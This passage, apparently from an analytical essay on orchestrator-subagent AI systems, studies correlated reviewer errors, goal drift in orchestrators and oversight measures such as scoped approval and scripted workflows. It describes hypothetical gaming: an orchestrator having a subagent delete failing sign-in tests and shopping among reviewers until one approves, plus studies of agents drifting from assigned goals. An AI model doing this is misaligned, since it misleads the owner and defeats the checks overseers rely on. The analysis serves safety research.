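| Independently | 10% | 0.1% | Practically none |
| Half of the misses are always the same faults | 10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| Always on the same faults | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Voting has the same limit. If all three subagents overlook a fault, they all vote that the code is fine, and the orchestrator has no sign that anything is wrong. Voting worked in the million-step experiment because errors on almost every step were rare and mostly random.

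*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much a second checker adds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and put five errors into each. GPT-5.4 and fresh instances of Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed them. The last column shows what two reviews would have found together if each missed errors independently of the other.

| Reviews | Errors found, of 150 | Expected if independent |
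|---|---|---|
| Claude once | 56 | – |
| GPT-5.4 once | 64 | – |
| Claude twice | 64 | 74 to 79 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 | 96 |

A second Claude review found only eight errors that the best first review had missed. Two Claude reviews shared about 52% of their findings, which is more than independent reviewers would share. Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews overlapped less, but still more than independent reviews would.

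Anthropic's advice about fresh reviewers came without a test, but Song's data also provide a rough one. On a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a fresh session and 27.1% when it reviewed it in the original session. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The errors found in fresh-session and same-session reviews overlapped about as much as the errors found in two reviews of the same kind, so the fresh context didn't noticeably change which errors Claude could find. The fresh reviewer also hadn't seen the original request, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh context.

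These results need some caution because a program matched each finding to the planted errors, and Song didn't check the matches by hand. The errors were described in Korean while many of the Claude reviews were in English, which may have lowered Claude's scores. Song also couldn't check the stored Claude reviews against the model's raw output.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula expresses the loss from shared errors as a number of independent votes:

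effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here *k* is the number of checkers, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*. When *r* is 0.5, even a thousand checkers are worth fewer than two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority answer was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may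 be defensible readings.

The problem also appears in newer models and on a different task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. An orchestrator therefore can't treat agreement among these models as three separate confirmations, even though they come from three different companies.

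The correlation is even higher in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Mixing models, briefs and evidence

One remedy is to use a different model for the second review. In Song's experiment, pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 found 21 more errors than using Claude twice. But much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since one of its reviews found as many errors as two of Claude's. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A different model also isn't necessarily a better checker.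 Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, both below Claude's 28.6%.

Two other comparisons favor mixing models but have a similar weakness. In *PROVE* (2026), which detects false answers to questions about medical images, every model did worst when it checked its own answers. The average score was 0.726 for self-checking and 0.821 when GPT-5.4, the strongest checker, did the checking, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among several models picked better answers than one model judging its own. Neither result shows whether several different models do better than the same number of equally good copies of one model.

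It is less clear which models to mix. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone had reached 93.3%. Weaker models can add independence and still lower accuracy by outvoting stronger ones. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best.

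Mixing models also takes extra effort, because subagents normally run on the orchestrator's model and the standard alternatives in Claude Code are all Claude models. Varying the briefs is easier, but rewording them may not be enough to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues instructed some judges to compare two answers directly and others to rate each answer separately first. On the main dataset, judges with different instructions shared as many errors as judges with the same instructions.

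Subagents are less likely to act alike when their briefs send them to different evidence. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that a fresh context adds no outside information and only changes how an agent processes what it has. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a checker can still improve on the same model's work by concentrating on one claim, looking up a source or redoing a calculation, although a shared blind spot remains if no check covers it. For the shop's login code, it therefore makes sense to have one subagent read the code, another try to sign in with expired and stolen links, and an ordinary test program confirm that each link works only once.

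## The orchestrator as the place where aims accumulate

A subagent may stop after four minutes, but the job can go on for days, and the orchestrator runs throughout. The main objection to relying on short-lived subagents for safety is that delegation moves the long horizon to the orchestrator rather than removing it from the system.

If "horizon" means hours of work or length of memory, the claim is hardly in dispute, because some instance has to keep working until the job is done and something has to record what has happened so far. If "horizon" means the distance in time to the outcomes an instance's behavior steers towards, the claim is a conjecture. It depends on aims forming through a long history or through training on whole jobs, which an orchestrator has and a short-lived subagent usually doesn't. Aims already in the weights don't need to move anywhere, since every subagent on the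 same model has them too.

### One instance sees the whole job

Suppose a job has 100 subtasks. For each one, the orchestrator writes a 300-token brief, and a subagent reads 20,000 tokens of files and tool results and returns a 1,000-token report. By the end, the orchestrator's context contains 100,000 tokens of reports and 30,000 tokens of briefs. Each subagent's context is only slightly longer than 20,000 tokens and contains information about the other 99 subtasks only if the orchestrator put it there.

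A single agent doing the same work would have accumulated about 2 million tokens, so delegation makes the longest context about 15 times shorter. That should reduce any drift that comes from length alone. But the orchestrator's context still covers the entire job. Almost a quarter of it is the orchestrator's own writing, and the rest is other instances' reports of their findings. If agents drift partly by imitating their own earlier behavior, as Arike and colleagues suggest, a history full of the agent's own decisions might encourage drift more than program code of the same length.

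The orchestrator also controls the subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, makes a single instance responsible for planning the task, creating and configuring the subagents, coordinating them and combining their results. In OpenAI's API, the main agent can message or interrupt a running subagent.

A change in the orchestrator's aims therefore affects all later work. Suppose the shop owner's orchestrator has come to treat passing the tests as the purpose of the job. In its 61st brief, it tells a subagent to get the remaining sign-in tests to pass. The subagent, which has never seen the owner's request, removes the two failing tests. It followed its brief, so it hasn't drifted, and its fresh context gave it no grounds to object. If every brief also quoted the owner's request in full, each new subagent would have a chance to notice the mismatch.

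An orchestrator can also get the result it is aiming for by choosing among honest reports. Suppose it asks fresh reviewers, one at a time, whether faulty login code is ready, and stops at the first approval. If each reviewer wrongly approves the code 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The orchestrator could then truthfully tell the owner that a fresh reviewer had approved the code. Copies of one model share many errors, so the actual chance would be lower, but normally still above 20%.

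More generally, a harmful whole can consist of parts that each look harmless, and often only the orchestrator's context contains all of them.

### Drift inherited from a transcript

An orchestrator continues its own transcript at every step, so it matters whether models correct a transcript that has already gone wrong. Menon and colleagues tested this in the simulated investment firm. GPT-4o mini ran the firm for 30 quarters and drifted from its assigned goal of maximizing profit. A newer model then received the whole record and managed the firm for ten more quarters under the same kind of pressure. If an agent invests its entire budget, its drift score is the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

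Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without step-by-step reasoning hadn't drifted when they ran the firm from the start, but they generally made the drift worse after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble following it.

In other versions, GPT-4o mini first had to pursue a temporary goal. Ten quarters after that phase ended, the newer model took over. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones while deaths among patients and messages from the administration pushed it to put the sickest first.

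| Simulation | What the newer model took over | Newer models that reliably returned to the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Investment firm | A run that drifted under pressure | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 |
| Investment firm | A run with a 16-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Investment firm | A run with a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
| Emergency room | A run under pressure | All except Qwen3-235B |
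| Emergency room | A run with a temporary goal | All except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The models did much better in the emergency room task, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. "Drift" in that task also means treating the sickest patients first, so resisting it isn't obviously good. Each result comes from only five to ten runs, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

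In the version with the 32-quarter temporary goal, most models that failed put all their new money into the right stocks but never sold the old ones. They applied the correct goal to new decisions but did not revise earlier ones. Similarly, an orchestrator that notices its plan was wrong might write better briefs from then on without assigning subagents to repair the work from the forty subtasks already finished.

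A fork, or a new model that takes over an orchestrator's session partway through, is in much the same position as these models. A fresh subagent receives only a brief, so drift should pass more easily to the orchestrator's own later steps than to its fresh subagents.

An orchestrator that never drifts from its goal is safer only if that goal was right to begin with. Menon and colleagues note that agents currently can't pursue goals steadily over long contexts, which limits the risk from deception and manipulation.

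Menon and colleagues, Arike and colleagues, and Saebo and colleagues all gave the whole job to one agent at a time. None of the three studies compared drift in an orchestrator with drift in a single agent, so they support the relocation argument only indirectly.

The investment firm would suit a direct comparison between single agents and orchestrators that delegate. In one group, each agent would read the news and the stakeholders' messages itself. In the other, an orchestrator would make the trades, while fresh subagents read the same material and reported on it. If the orchestrators drifted as much as the single agents, delegation would have given no protection. They might well drift less, because a subagent asked about a company's emissions could leave the persuasive parts of a message out of its report. Giving some subagents the original goal along with their subtask would test whether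 they can return a drifting orchestrator to that goal.

### Training the orchestrator and freezing the subagents

Developers can also deliberately build long-range planning into the orchestrator. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2.5, used reinforcement learning to train the model to direct a swarm of subagents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. Moonshot's method, which it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, updated the orchestrator's weights and left the subagents' weights unchanged.

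Freezing the subagents avoids a problem with assigning credit. Suppose 40 subagents contribute to an answer that is wrong because one of them misread a table. If training adjusted all 40, it might discourage what the other 39 did well. When the subagents are frozen, training can treat them like any other tool, and the reward for the whole job shapes only the orchestrator's choices, such as how it splits the task, what it writes in the briefs and which reports it uses. If a choice at step 10 improves the result at step 1,000, only the orchestrator can learn from it.

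The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives Moonshot's figures for the size of these swarms. Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 over 4,000. If both maximums apply to the same run, each subagent averages about 15 steps in K2.5 and 13 in K2.6. On that assumption, jobs got longer because each orchestrator directed more subagents, while each subagent's run stayed short.

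Moonshot's training also used a measure called critical steps, which is the length of the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. If three subagents split a 30-step job evenly and work at the same time, the chain is 10 steps long. If one does 28 steps and the other two do one each, it is 28 steps long. According to the survey, the measure penalizes orchestrators that only appear to divide the work. Without such a penalty, training that rewards parallel work could create an unintended aim by teaching an orchestrator to start subagents that contribute nothing.

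In Carlsmith's terms, the orchestrator's episode is the whole job, while the frozen subagents have no episode in this training. The training therefore pushes only the orchestrator to plan far ahead. This doesn't show that the orchestrator cares about anything after the job ends, or that what it learned is harmful, since the training was meant to teach it to plan well.

Aims may not stay concentrated in the orchestrator after training. If the finished product uses the trained model as both orchestrator and subagent, every subagent has the orchestrator's learned tendencies in its weights. A subagent's narrow brief and short run limit how far it can act on those tendencies, but it isn't a simpler kind of system than the orchestrator.

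Other researchers train the subagents instead. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes a shift during 2025 towards training subagents that serve a frozen main agent. In one method, a search subagent earns a reward when the frozen model answers a question correctly from the documents it found, so training does reward a short-lived instance for what happens after it has reported. The survey also covers trained subagents that plan for the main agent or decide how much computation it should spend. When a subagent does the planning, training has taught the subagent to plan, rather than the main agent that persists.

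It is hard to know which approach companies favor. Of the industrial systems in the survey of orchestration traces, Kimi K2.5 was the only one whose maker had publicly said it trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

### One transcript to read

If aims accumulate in the orchestrator, people at least know where to look. In the example with 100 subtasks, the orchestrator's context is about 6% of all the text. At 240 words a minute, a person could read the orchestrator's context in about 7 hours, while the subagents' 2 million tokens would take more than 100 hours. Menon and colleagues recommend carefully monitoring agents' contexts when several agents work on a long task, to reduce the risk of inherited drift.

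However, the orchestrator's transcript leaves out whatever its subagents left out of their reports, such as blocked pages. Reading a random sample of the subagents' transcripts as well would catch some of these omissions.

Taking away the orchestrator's tools makes inspection easier still. An orchestrator that can only delegate or finish, like AOrchestra's, has to put every intended effect on the world into a brief, which the harness can store and check. It can still request anything the subagents' tools allow, so protection depends on checking the briefs and restricting those tools.

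*ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system for long investigations, restricts its orchestrator in a similar way. The orchestrator can create tasks, wait for them, use a shared message board and prepare a report, but at first it has no tool for sending the report to the user. The harness adds that tool only after the tasks finish or a time limit passes, and it sets a minimum number of reviews. Subagents that have finished a task become reviewers automatically, so the orchestrator can't keep asking reviewers until one approves.

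*ArcticSwarm*'s orchestrator still has a long horizon, though. It can take up to 1,200 turns, compared with 200 for a subagent. The subagents also keep their histories from one task to the next, so its reviewers are less independent than fresh ones would be.

### Restarting from a written plan

The instance that holds the plan doesn't have to persist for the whole job. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor came to restart its planners. In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

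Cursor then separated the roles of planner, worker and judge. Planners can start sub-planners for particular areas, and workers complete their tasks without considering the wider project. At the end of each cycle, the judge decides whether to continue, and any new cycle starts fresh. With this design, hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week.

The project's history is then in the code and the written tasks, so no single context has to contain all of it. For memory, this is a good answer to the relocation argument. Lin says the design prevents tunnel vision in individual agents, but that Cursor still needs periodic fresh starts to combat drift. He gives no measurements, and by "drift" he may mean losing focus more than acquiring a new aim.

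The written plan can carry an aim across a restart. Suppose the shop's orchestrator writes "Top priority: all sign-in tests pass" in the plan near the end of the day. The next morning, a fresh orchestrator reads that line with no record of why it was written. It can't tell that the owner never said this, so it may follow the line more strictly than the first orchestrator would have. It also starts with a program with two tests missing, just as the models in the investment firm took over a portfolio of the wrong stocks.

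A plan, unlike a transcript, is short enough for a person to compare with the original request. It would also help to keep the request in a file that no agent can edit, and to have the harness put that file before the plan in every new planner's context.

### Letting a script hold the plan

A program can take over much of an orchestrator's work. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes a script, and ordinary software then runs it and starts the subagents. Anthropic distinguishes workflows from ordinary subagents by who holds the plan. With ordinary subagents, Claude decides turn by turn what runs next, whereas a workflow follows its script. A simplified script for converting 500 files to another programming language might look like this:

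```
for each file in files_to_convert:
    new_file = subagent("Convert this file. Keep its behavior the same.", file)
    review   = subagent("List any differences in behavior.", file, new_file)
    if review lists a difference:
        add file to list_for_a_person
```

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that Claude Code normally has to plan and carry out a task in the same context window, which works well for many coding tasks but can break down on long ones. A script can choose the model for each subagent and give each subagent a separate copy of the code. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, one session can run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel this way.

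A script has no growing context, so it can't drift. The instructions for the 500th file are the same as for the first, and a person can read them before anything runs. The script still contains the aims the orchestrator had when writing it, but nothing that happens during the run can change them.

However, the script can't respond to anything its author didn't foresee. If the twelfth file shows that the whole conversion is a mistake, the script above will still convert the other 488. A script can also impose several stages of subagents on a job that doesn't need them, as may have happened with the small repairs in Li and colleagues' comparison.

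Scripts suit work whose steps are known in advance, such as the large migrations and bug searches Anthropic suggests. A job with many surprises may need ten scripts, each based on the results of the last. The model that reads those results and writes the next script is again a long-running orchestrator, although it makes far fewer decisions than one that writes every subagent's brief.

### Approval, scope and authority

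A person can also approve the plan before the orchestrator starts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, said that the user and the model should first agree on a scope of autonomy. The scope includes the subgoals the model may pursue, the costs and side effects the user accepts, and the points where the model must stop and ask. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost, and required every scope to include a timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. For an orchestrator, the timer limits its own run as well as its subagents'.

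A user who approves a plan once can catch a bad aim already in it, but not one that develops in later briefs. Approving every brief would catch more in principle, but few people would read 100 of them carefully. OpenAI warned that too many trivial confirmations could lead users to approve everything automatically. A sensible compromise would be to ask for approval again only when a brief goes beyond the agreed scope.

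The 2025 version also ranked instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results and the model's own earlier messages had no authority unless a higher instruction gave them some. By default, then, instructions in a subagent's report have no authority over the orchestrator if the report arrives as a tool result. The brief's authority over the subagent depends on which role the application labels it with. Under these rules, it would have a user's authority if labeled as a user message, but none by default if labeled as a tool result.

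OpenAI listed starting subagents alongside hacking and deception as high-risk activities, which a model may undertake only with explicit authorization. A model that delegated had to make sure that its subagents, and any that they started in turn, stayed within the same scope and obeyed requests to stop. An orchestrator therefore couldn't give its subagents more freedom than it had itself. OpenAI also prohibited models from adopting goals such as self-preservation or collecting computing power, data and credentials. These rules describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models didn't yet fully follow them.

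OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and described the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. He points out a new note that a model shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. So an orchestrator whose owner has told it not to touch the customer database shouldn't brief a subagent to change it. Under the new version, models should also support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report any evidence of misalignment. But OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from a level nobody can override to one that users can override.

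Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets rules of action, with Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue. That difference may matter for delegation, because a rule about a particular job reaches a subagent only if someone passes it on, while whatever good character training succeeds in producing is in the weights of every instance.

OpenAI's rule about scope relies on the orchestrator to pass the limits on, which is a weakness if the orchestrator's aims have shifted or compaction has removed a limit from its context. It would be safer for the harness to attach the user's approved scope to every brief. OpenAI proposed recording scopes in a structured form to help the platform enforce and audit them, and these records would also make scopes easier to attach.

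Following the ranking of authority also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to its goal. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in a user message. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so more often than the remaining models. Yet Qwen3-235B was the only newer model that failed to recover fully in all five takeover tests.
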